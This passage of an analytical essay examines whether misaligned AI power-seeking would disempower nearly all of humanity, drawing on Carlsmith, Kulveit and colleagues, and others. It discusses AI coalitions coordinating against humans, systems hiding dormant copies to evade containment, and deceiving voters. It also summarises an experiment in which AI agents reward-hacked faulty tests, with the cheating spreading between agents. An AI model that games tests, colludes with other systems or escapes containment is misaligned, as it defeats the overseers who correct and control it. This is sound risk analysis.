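### An illustration with three voting blocs

A group's share of resources can shrink without its share of power shrinking. Suppose people and AI systems settle every important question by a vote, with votes proportional to resources, and a proposal passes if it gets more than half of the votes. Two rival AI blocs hold 45% each and humans hold 10%.

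Suppose two AI blocs each hold 45% of the votes, humans hold the other 10%, and decisions need a majority. Any two of the three can form a majority, so humans have as much say as either AI bloc. If the AI blocs unite, humans have no say, even though they still hold 10% of the votes.

Other small changes have the same effect.

| Arrangement, with humans always holding 10% | Can human votes decide the outcome? |
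|---|---|
| Two rival AI blocs with 45% each | Yes, whenever the blocs disagree |
| The same two blocs, always voting together | No |
| One AI bloc with 51% and another with 39% | No, because the larger bloc needs no partner |
| Three rival AI blocs with 30% each | No, because two blocs win with 60%, and one bloc plus the humans has only 40% |
| Two rival AI blocs with 45% each, but proposals need two-thirds | No, because one bloc plus the humans has only 55% |

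Surprisingly, humans are worse off with three rival blocs than in the original example, even though more AI systems are competing. Two equal blocs can deadlock and need someone to break the tie, but three can't deadlock in this way. So more competition among AI systems doesn't by itself make a multipolar world safer for people.

This arithmetic depends on the stronger parties obeying the vote. A bloc that loses by 55 to 45 still has more than four times the humans' resources, so it would need a reason beyond the rules to comply. Fear of losing a war might be that reason. If strength simply adds up and the larger side wins any fight, then 55 beats 45 in a war as well, and the humans matter just as much as they did in the vote. But a war, unlike an election, may leave the losers with nothing. Once the humans and their ally have destroyed the other bloc, the ally has at least 45 to the humans'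 10 and no longer needs them, because the rivalry that gave the humans their influence is over.

Humans also have to act as one. If they split into two groups with 5% each, neither group alone can give an AI bloc a majority, since 45% and 5% make exactly half. The AI blocs have to disagree about the things that matter to humans, because rivals on everything else could still agree to divide the humans' 10% between them. The shares also have to stay roughly stable, which they wouldn't if one side grew at 20% a year and the other at 2%. Any lasting arrangement to share power would have to account for all these conditions.

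Even if misaligned systems held most of the world's resources, the fifth premise would still depend on who sided with whom and whether anyone could make the winners keep a bargain.

### Would misaligned systems keep one another in check?

Aschenbrenner thinks that rivalry would provide much of people's protection from misaligned AI. He sees human society as a collection of badly motivated individuals, companies and countries that restrain each other by competing. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest militaries, and Amazon has enormous economic power. He regards both as misaligned with human interests in general, and expects competition and correction to restrain misaligned AI much as they restrain other misaligned agents. People would also already have many other AI systems that they could use against a dangerous one.

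He doesn't expect this to be difficult. The American military would have strong reasons to make sure its AI systems would fight China's. People could also target the hardware by using the navy to stop chip shipments or firing missiles at data centres. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another of the report's reviewers, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. Bales's suggestion that humans might ally with some AI systems against others is also relevant, since the example with two 45% blocs shows how much difference such an alliance could make.

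Carlsmith, replying to Aschenbrenner, distinguishes a balance of power among AI systems from one that includes humans. He imagines a world of very powerful, unconscious systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so they hold each other in check and none takes over. But humans and their institutions can no longer compete with any of them, and the future is devoted to maximising clicks. Aschenbrenner's own examples differ from this. Amazon's competitors, regulators and customers are all human or run by humans, so some people keep their influence whichever of them wins.

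The objection therefore also has to show how humans would remain competitive in a world with many powerful AI systems. Carlsmith sees two ways this could happen. People might build aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones, which would be excellent but may be too hard. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as cyberdefence, control of computing hardware, existing armies, and any useful work they can get from misaligned systems. He thinks this would mostly be a temporary fix if AI capabilities kept growing. People who wanted a misaligned system to win a fight on their behalf would have reason to give it more resources and more freedom to act, which in the voting illustration means handing votes to one of the AI blocs.

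He is also less confident about hardware. Once trained, a system may not need a large share of the world's computing power to be a serious threat. It could buy or steal what it needed, and there might be too many dangerous projects for any navy to deal with.

Aschenbrenner also argues that for humans to lose power to many AI systems, the systems would all have to fail in a very similar way and work together from the beginning to deceive people. There would be plenty of chances for one of them to give the others away. Carlsmith answers that this conflates correlated misalignment, correlated deception and active collaboration. He finds correlated misalignment very plausible. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The same could happen with a partial solution, if it worked only on weaker systems or cost so much that its users fell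 behind. Given widespread misalignment, he expects a lot of deception, but without a common plan. He thinks collaboration is possible but doesn't assume it.

This answers the charge of coincidence well, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Systems can share a cause of misalignment without sharing a goal, as the click-maximisers do. If misalignment were correlated, people would have no AI allies they could trust, but they could still play rival systems off against one another for as long as people had something to offer.

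Collaboration between AI systems would also remove that chance. Carlsmith notes in the report that copies of one system may be able to coordinate and share information much better than groups of people can, and that even systems with fairly different objectives might coordinate against humans. Companies tend to run many copies of a few models, so a million agents may amount to only a handful of potential blocs.

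A commenter on Christiano's post added that AI systems might merge their objectives and so avoid the coordination costs that limit how large a human company can usefully grow. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge while others allowed it in order to get ahead, until one AI controlled a whole economy and then overpowered everyone else. Christiano thought this would make his scenario worse but would not change its broad outline.

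Bales mentions a coalition of AI systems that sign a binding contract to seize control and use it for every member's goals. Even systems with narrow goals might sign if taking control were easy enough, though he says this relies on strong assumptions about their power and ability to coordinate. He thinks the prospects for cooperation depend on whether the systems can do the reasoning it requires, whether humans have anything to offer an alliance, and whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. He also imagines the opposite case, in which some systems care about humans and build safeguards for them.

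Aschenbrenner concluded that catastrophe depends on either long-lasting, correlated deception or a very sudden jump in AI capabilities. The click-maximisers seem to be a counterexample, since their story involves neither, but Carlsmith stipulates that humans can't compete with them. The real disagreement is about whether people would fall that far behind, and counting the AI systems doesn't resolve it.

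### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Some evidence now exists on how bad behaviour passes from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, but an agent could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

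When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. He traced much of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

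Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

The experiment closest to a cascade used 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and didn't label any submission as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments in which Vaid directly controlled what agents saw, but it is consistent with their results.

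Warnings reduced cheating in the networks. After three rounds, cheating stood at 12% when the honest agents posted messages saying that the test was faulty, and at 30% when they didn't. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate's warning if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. This bears on Aschenbrenner's hope that some AI systems would expose others, because agents did heed an honest teammate, but much less once the cheat was officially accepted.

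The study supports the idea that failures can spread without a plan. Nobody retrained the agents, yet the same model that seldom cheated alone cheated nearly every time when placed with certain other agents. Testing systems one at a time can therefore miss behaviour that appears when they work together, which makes it harder to estimate aggregate risk from individual results.

Vaid's experiments are much weaker evidence about power. An agent that cheated got a passing mark on a programming exercise but gained no money, hardware or control over anyone. The agents copied a method that worked, which is different from forming a coalition against their supervisors. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

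Whether the habit carried over to a new problem depended on the setting. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. None of these results resembled the end of Christiano's scenario, where people can't get rid of the systems that failed.

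The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But 14 of the 17 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so their agents were very similar. Vaid didn't build large networks that mixed the two models, so the experiments don't show whether a minority of agents like Claude can stop cheating from spreading among the others.

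## Which causes of lost human control the premise counts

The fifth premise counts only the power that people lose through misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote to his probabilities, Carlsmith explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong humans and scenarios in which misalignment causes a catastrophe without any power-seeking. So people could end up as powerless as the premise describes without the premise being true.

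A useful test is whether nearly everyone would still have lost power if every AI system had behaved as its designers intended. If so, the loss didn't depend on misaligned power-seeking. The test sorts most cases correctly, but it fails if misaligned systems take power that people were about to lose anyway, because the premise would still be true.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of civilisation because AI replaces them in one role after another. Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't function without people. Voting and consumer choice help, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work and thought may matter more. They also think it is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a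 society without it.

People earn money by working and spend it, so companies make what people want. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, companies that insist on human staff and oversight will lose business to those that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

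People might stay rich after that, through shares or government payments, while a growing share of the economy served AI operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

Culture, too, has always needed people to carry its ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a widespread belief could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on most stories, news and arguments, an ideology could keep spreading even as it wrecked people's lives. Human culture could still survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce a great deal of new art but are marginal within modern states.

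Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less, and could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

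Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these institutions to correct one another could backfire. If governments shared out the wealth AI produced, for example, people would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

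Kulveit and colleagues say that all this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". The fifth premise doesn't require coordination, so that alone wouldn't exclude it. But they also make the stronger claim that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully pursues the goals it was given. If people lose power this way, no system has misbehaved in Carlsmith's sense, and the premise is false no matter how much power they lose.

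The word "unintentional" can cause confusion here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and Carlsmith uses the same word for the disempowerment in his sixth premise. In the gradual case, nobody intends the overall outcome, but Carlsmith's premise more specifically requires misaligned power-seeking.

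Real cases would probably be harder to classify. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include AI systems making people more reliant on them. Suppose a company's AI adviser tried to protect its position by encouraging clients to depend on it, against its designers' wishes. The power it gained that way would count towards the premise, but an outsider might think clients kept the adviser only because it was good at its job. Companies are also hard to classify. Carlsmith treats an organisation made up mainly of people as a human agent, but he doesn't say when a company that keeps automating its jobs stops being one.

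### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that gradual disempowerment isn't an existential threat by itself. If AI systems do what people ask, people can order them to stop, or to help rebuild the institutions that have decayed. On this view, the loss of control becomes permanent only if the systems refuse to give power back, which would be misaligned power-seeking.

Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He disagrees with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks safety work should concentrate on situations with many groups of people and many AI systems. Carlsmith writes that he would feel substantially better about the future if people could reliably make an AI system do what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues think this wouldn't be enough.

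Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to competition. A company that gave jobs back to people would lose out to its rivals, and a country that took AI out of its army would be weaker than its neighbours. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could reverse the process alone, but it is less convincing about governments acting together, since they would have obedient AI systems to help them monitor and enforce an agreement. They reply that businesses and AI-driven culture would make such cooperation harder. Irreversibility is still the weakest part of their case, because the plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons they offer can't establish that recovery would be impossible.

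Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios treat technology as what drives history and leave out how people respond. He cites Roland's image, in *War and Technology*, of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it, so they depict a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

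The charge is somewhat unfair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether markets, states and culture could restrain one another, ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and propose ways to protect human influence. But they say much more about why resistance might fail than about what it would look like, so Jedlička is right that their path looks smoother than history usually is. His argument makes that particular path less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he predicts. A government that feared unrest might also automate its police sooner.

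### People who use AI to rule other people

AI could also help a small group take power from everyone else. Carlsmith measures alignment against what a system's designers intend, and he notes that their intentions may be bad. If a dictator builds an army of AI systems that obeys every order, the systems are aligned, so the fifth premise would be false even if nearly everyone else were permanently powerless.

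Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state helps explain why AI makes this more dangerous. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse or change sides. Obedient AI soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. They also wouldn't build up power of their own or challenge the ruler for reasons of conscience.

The systems wouldn't have to be APS systems, because the people using them could do the planning. The people who made Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose its target and purpose. People could use a much more capable hacking or surveillance system in the same way to help carry out a coup, so a human takeover might be possible before the first of Carlsmith's premises came true.

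Better alignment could therefore make AI systems less likely to seize power for themselves, but more reliable as troops for a would-be dictator.

It may be hard to tell from the outside which kind of takeover has happened. Carlsmith's list of ways a misaligned system might gain influence includes backing particular politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. If an AI system helped a general into office because the general would give it more computing power, the coup would be part of the system's own power-seeking, but not if the general made the plan and the system only followed orders. If the general's systems stopped obeying a few years later, any power they took after that would count.

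### Handing over control on purpose

Carlsmith allows that people may be right to share power with AI, but he objects to their losing it to "artificial systems we've lost control over". He wants people to choose any sharing deliberately, "with full knowledge of what we were doing and why", though he doesn't say that a free choice would justify giving away nearly all their power. A handover that met his standard wouldn't make the fifth premise true, even if it were a mistake, because people would have meant the systems to have that power.

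In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about this kind of choice. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

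Mills also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency and had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

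Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said he opposes AI governing society but often welcomes AI completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its article. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported a handover.

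At the end of the month, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. They also warned that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, people could lose control without the misalignment that the fifth premise requires.

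Wang, Altman and Amodei all publicly oppose letting AI govern society, but it is harder to say where completing tasks ends and governing begins. Driving a car is a task, but so are advising a minister on which law to pass, drafting the law, interpreting it and checking that people obey it. An AI system that does all four of these legal tasks does much of the work of government. As in Sienicki and Sienicki's example of step-by-step delegation, people could approve each task without ever deciding to hand over all of them. They wouldn't have chosen that outcome with full knowledge, and no misaligned system would have imposed it on them. Carlsmith's contrast between chosen and imposed disempowerment doesn't cover this case, and his fifth premise doesn't count it.

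Choice is even harder to tell from imposition when people are resigned to losing control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the force driving society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that Ball thinks people accept this because they believe it is inevitable, and that he urged his audience to reject it.

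Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that someone who builds AI at a large company told her permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but knows of no better plan, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all.

When people give up power under pressure, whether the loss counts toward the fifth premise depends on where the pressure comes from. The loss would count if misaligned AI systems threatened people into giving up power. Their choice would be like that of a shopkeeper who pays protection money, which few people would call free. If people instead gave up power because they feared falling behind another company or country, the loss wouldn't count.

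Believing that the outcome is inevitable can also help cause it. Jedlička uses the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers think it will and all withdraw their money. Similarly, people who could prevent a handover might not try because they assume nobody can.

### A vote won by persuasion

Suppose that in 2065 every country holds a referendum, and large majorities vote to give AI systems permanent authority over their governments. Whether this makes the fifth premise true depends on what led to the vote.

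| What led to the vote | Does the loss of power count? |
|---|---|
| Voters understood the proposal and wanted it | No |
| Voters feared a rival country whose AI systems obeyed its government | No |
| A company ordered its AI systems to win the vote with false claims | No, because the systems did what their designers wanted |
| The systems decided to deceive voters because their objectives were flawed | Yes |
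| The systems decided to campaign because their objectives were flawed, but told voters the whole truth | Arguable |

If AI systems gained control by winning a majority vote, the loss of human control could still count under the premise. Carlsmith includes manipulating politics among his examples of power-seeking, and he says a misaligned system might recruit people by deceiving them or by appealing to their morals. He also thinks misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open with some human support. So if the systems won the vote through deception they planned themselves, against their designers' intentions, the vote was one of the ways they took power.

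The honest campaign is harder to classify. The wording of the premise suggests that it counts, because nobody intended the systems to seek power. But if voters agreed knowing everything relevant, including that the systems had started campaigning without permission, they met Carlsmith's own standard for a choice. It seems best not to count this case, since people would have knowingly given the systems their power. This depends on what voters intended, whereas Carlsmith's definition looks at what designers intended.

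The difference between voters and designers matters even more if there is no vote. If a company secretly built an AI system to rule the world and succeeded, the system would be doing what its designers intended. The fifth premise therefore wouldn't count the result, even though the company had imposed it on almost everyone alive. Amodei's demand for democratic legitimacy rules this out, but Carlsmith's definition of alignment doesn't, because the definition isn't meant to settle whose intentions should prevail.

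Even the designers' intentions can be unclear. They might think a system is likely to seek power, hope that it won't, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, but admits that this choice isn't especially principled. Investigators in 2065 would also have trouble finding out why the systems had campaigned and whether voters would otherwise have decided differently, because the systems under investigation would by then be running the government.

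### What the estimate leaves out

Humanity could be permanently disempowered by another route even if the fifth premise is false. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 5% in 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Both figures cover only misaligned power-seeking. He calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds even for that risk, and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the 5% for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, such as by systems that don't qualify as APS. This addition doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, human dictators with obedient AI, or a deliberate handover.

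Estimating the total risk of permanent disempowerment requires a separate estimate for causes other than misaligned power-seeking. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned power-seeking has a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that something else will. The other causes then add 9.5 percentage points, for a total of 14.5%.

The 10% would depend on why misaligned systems hadn't taken over. If nobody had managed to build AI that powerful, most of the other routes would be closed too. But if people had learned to make powerful AI do what its designers wanted, they would all remain open, and a human takeover might have become easier.

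## Nearly all of humanity: partial, regional and shared losses

Carlsmith gives no percentage for the "~all" in the fifth premise, but the tilde at least means that trivial exceptions don't make the premise false. Humanity would still count as disempowered if misaligned systems ran the world but had overlooked a few isolated people. His wording leaves no room for exceptions when he explains his 40%, where he contrasts a trillion dollars of damage with "the complete disempowerment of humanity".

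Choosing a percentage wouldn't help much. The world has more than 8 billion people, so a threshold of 99% would let about 80 million keep their power, nearly the population of Germany. A country of that size with its own army, laboratories and factories would be a serious obstacle to the AI systems. A threshold of 99.9999% would exempt only about 8,000 people, but they could be subsistence farmers or the commanders of the world's armies.

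### Counting people or measuring shares

The clause can be read as a headcount, the fraction of people who have lost power, or as a share, the proportion of power over the future that humans collectively still hold. Carlsmith's wording supports both readings. He writes of "~all humans", which sounds like a headcount, but his concern that humans might be "left out" of a world run by competing AI systems sounds more like a share.

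The readings can give different results because people don't hold power equally. In Bales's case of a single human dictator, nearly everyone has lost power by headcount, yet humans still hold all the power. Conversely, everyone could keep an equal part in human institutions that no longer controlled much.

A person's say in civilisation's future depends on their part in human institutions and on how much those institutions control. If either falls to almost nothing, so does the person's say. The premise is mainly about losing that say, so it is natural to count how many people have lost nearly all of theirs in either way.

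| Case | Headcount reading | Share reading | Who has almost no say left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes one continent for good | Premise false | Premise false, at least at first | The people of that continent |
| AI rules everywhere, with a few human collaborators | Premise true | Premise false if the collaborators' power is really theirs | Nearly everyone |
| Everyone has local self-government, but humans hold 1% of resources for ever | Premise false if local power counts | Premise true if power follows resources | Everyone, unless the 1% gives them influence over the rest |

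### A lost continent

If misaligned systems permanently seized one continent and no other, the result might be the worst political disaster in history. But even if that continent were Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, billions of people elsewhere would still govern themselves.

The share of power humans kept would depend on what the continent contained. If it had a tenth of the world's people but most of the world's chip factories, losing it would reduce human power by much more than a tenth.

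The human share of the world's resources could also keep falling after the fighting stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that advanced AI systems depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. He thinks a system would need all five to operate worldwide but could survive in one region with only some of them. A whole continent would probably have all five. If the economy of a continent held by AI systems grew much faster than the human one, the systems could end up with nearly all of the world's resources without taking more territory or disempowering anyone else.

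### A few human collaborators

In the second case, misaligned systems hold power everywhere, but 10,000 people work with them and have real influence over the systems' actions. Carlsmith's list of ways to obtain human labour includes payment and promises of wealth, power, health or happiness, so some people could benefit from a takeover. By headcount, more than 99.999% of people have lost their power, so the premise is true.

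The share reading depends on whether the collaborators' influence is their own. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes in a blog post that people who lose power across the board may still have whatever power the stronger party grants them. A collaborator whom the systems can dismiss at any time has only this granted influence, as a king's favourite does. If the systems give way in a disagreement because they need the collaborators' factories or soldiers, humans still hold some of the power. If the systems give way only when it suits them, the human share is close to zero and the two readings give the same result.

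Even if the collaborators' influence is their own, the premise still seems true, because nearly everyone else has no part in that influence. This would change if the collaborators were accountable to other people. For example, an elected government that bargained with AI systems and could still lose office would give its voters some say, even if only a few ministers ever spoke to the systems.

### One per cent for ever

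In the third case, everyone keeps a local government that responds to them, but humans together hold only 1% of the world's resources, and this never changes.

The figure doesn't determine how well people live. World output is now around $14,000 per person a year, and 1% of that is $140, which would mean destitution. But if AI made the economy a thousand times larger and the population stayed the same, people sharing 1% of it would be ten times richer on average than they are today.

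It doesn't determine how much influence they have either. The Netherlands produces roughly 1% of the world's output, but nobody calls the Dutch disempowered. They can form alliances, persuade their neighbours and try to increase their share, and they deal with people who are about as capable as they are.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that a more extreme version of this case is likely if AI development continues on its current path. In this version, humans survive and may live very well, but AI systems take almost all of the universe's resources. The post cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. One percent of these would be 40 million galaxies, and in the post's forecast humans get far less than that.

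The argument is mostly that technologically mature AI systems could look after a small human civilisation with very few resources, because they would be short of matter and computing power rather than know-how. They would also have no reason to exploit it. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but superintelligent systems would have no use for human labour. The systems would still have to care slightly about people, much as people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort. The post suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce this much concern.

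Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources available in the long run. This makes survival more plausible but does little to make it plausible that humanity would get the 1%, which is at least ten million times as much. AI systems that were willing to keep people alive might easily refuse to give them that much.

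Several people who replied to the post doubted that humans would even survive. One called the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", because humans would die out if the systems valued them slightly less and would get real power if they were valued slightly more. Another repeated an analogy of Yudkowsky's. For AI systems that surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would be a sacrifice comparable to a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, but billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Others answered that people do spend a little on preserving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the AI systems' resources would be plenty for humanity. The billionaire analogy shows that needing very little isn't enough to get help. It is weaker as a prediction, since a billionaire faces billions of possible claimants and the AI systems might see humanity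 as a single one.

Another post, *Levels of Doom*, explains why such a future would count as disempowerment even if people were happy in it. It describes a good future as one where anyone who wants to can become far more capable than humans are now, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". In a disempowered future, AI systems might let some people grow, but only into ornamental roles. The permanent ceiling also separates the third case from the Netherlands, since nobody has fixed the Dutch share for ever.

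The third case therefore makes the premise true if the 1% gives people no influence over the other 99%. It could give them some, since a small share can sometimes decide an outcome, as with the voting blocs. If it doesn't, people would help decide how their town runs but not what civilisation as a whole does.

### How people might come to share power

Carlsmith assumes that people won't normally let AI systems keep power they have gained through misaligned behaviour. But he allows that people may sometimes be unable to take it back, or unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. An AI system might have made so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet or scrapping every computer. Or it might control weapons so powerful that continuing to fight it would be extremely destructive.

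Governments might well decide that the most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's response plan would do too much harm. These include cutting off electricity and industrial production, and he warns that losing electricity could threaten life support on an enormous scale. He argues that leaders would be more willing to act if they had already made supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient. How much power people would let an AI system keep could therefore depend partly on preparations that have little to do with AI.

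Carlsmith mentions two kinds of outcome, compromising with the systems and confining their influence to some limited domain. He describes neither in detail, but his examples suggest what they might look like. A system with powerful weapons might agree to something like an armistice, with each side keeping what it had because a war would ruin both. If copies of a system had spread across the internet, people might rebuild banks, hospitals and power grids on separate networks and leave the old one to the copies.

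Carlsmith treats both outcomes as falling short of the fifth premise. He finds them strange to imagine and doesn't analyse them in depth, but he says such a world would probably already be in a dire state. He also doubts that the arrangement would last, since the systems would still have reasons and opportunities to take more.

### Would a partial loss grow?

This doubt is stronger over centuries than over the years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that the AI systems break the arrangement and take everything. The arrangement then has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. A deal made in 2060 would probably still hold in 2070, even though it would almost certainly fail eventually.

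But people would also have motives and opportunities to remove the systems. If every year also brings a 2% chance that they do so for good, the systems eventually win in only one case out of three. The risk might also shrink as defences improve. If the chance of a breakout starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance that one ever happens is only about 10%, even if people can never remove the systems. Carlsmith gives a good reason to think the risk is more than zero. To show that a shared arrangement would probably end in total loss, he would also need to show that the risk persists and outweighs the chance of recovery.

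Whether a partial loss becomes total depends largely on whether the systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which would give them a lasting reason to expand. Carlsmith allows that misaligned systems might have limited time horizons, which is one of his reasons for doubting the fourth premise. A system with modest long-term goals is harder to predict. It might not try to take more than it had. But if it expected people to keep trying to destroy it, it could decide that the only safe course was to disempower them, so people's attempts to recover everything could make a total loss more likely.

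The systems' opportunities would depend partly on how long people stayed vigilant. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once people relaxed their containment measures. Governments would therefore have to keep funding containment through recessions, elections and wars, since a single lapse would be enough for the system to restart.

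Other AI systems could help stop a partial loss from spreading to nearly all of humanity. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant suggests that a world already full of very capable AI would be harder to take over, because many systems would have a stake in preventing it. This helps only if enough of those systems are aligned or would themselves lose from a takeover.

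*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a possible period in which the first human-level AI systems refuse to build anything much smarter because they don't know how to align it with their own interests either. If they could enforce a lasting pause, neither they nor humans would have an overwhelming advantage, perhaps for decades. One commenter found this unlikely and expected AI systems to favour rapid progress.

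The three cases differ in how secure the remaining human power would be. People outside the lost continent could deter an attack for as long as they kept up militarily. The collaborators would be safe while the systems needed them, which might not be long. People with 1% of everything could neither threaten the systems nor offer them much, so they would depend on the systems' goodwill. According to the forum post, sufficiently competent AI systems would stop their own values from drifting, so even slight goodwill could last indefinitely. If the systems had that goodwill to begin with, the third case would be the most stable.

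### How recent work grades loss of control

Researchers and governments now often call these outcomes "loss of control". Most of their definitions grade it by the harm done or the difficulty of recovery, and few address how many people lose power.

Chin and colleagues distinguish three nested scales at which people can lose control: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. For individuals, they cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until researchers removed it without warning. Those people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. For groups, they give the example of Klarna, a financial technology company that replaced much of its customer service staff with AI and later began hiring people again because service had got worse.

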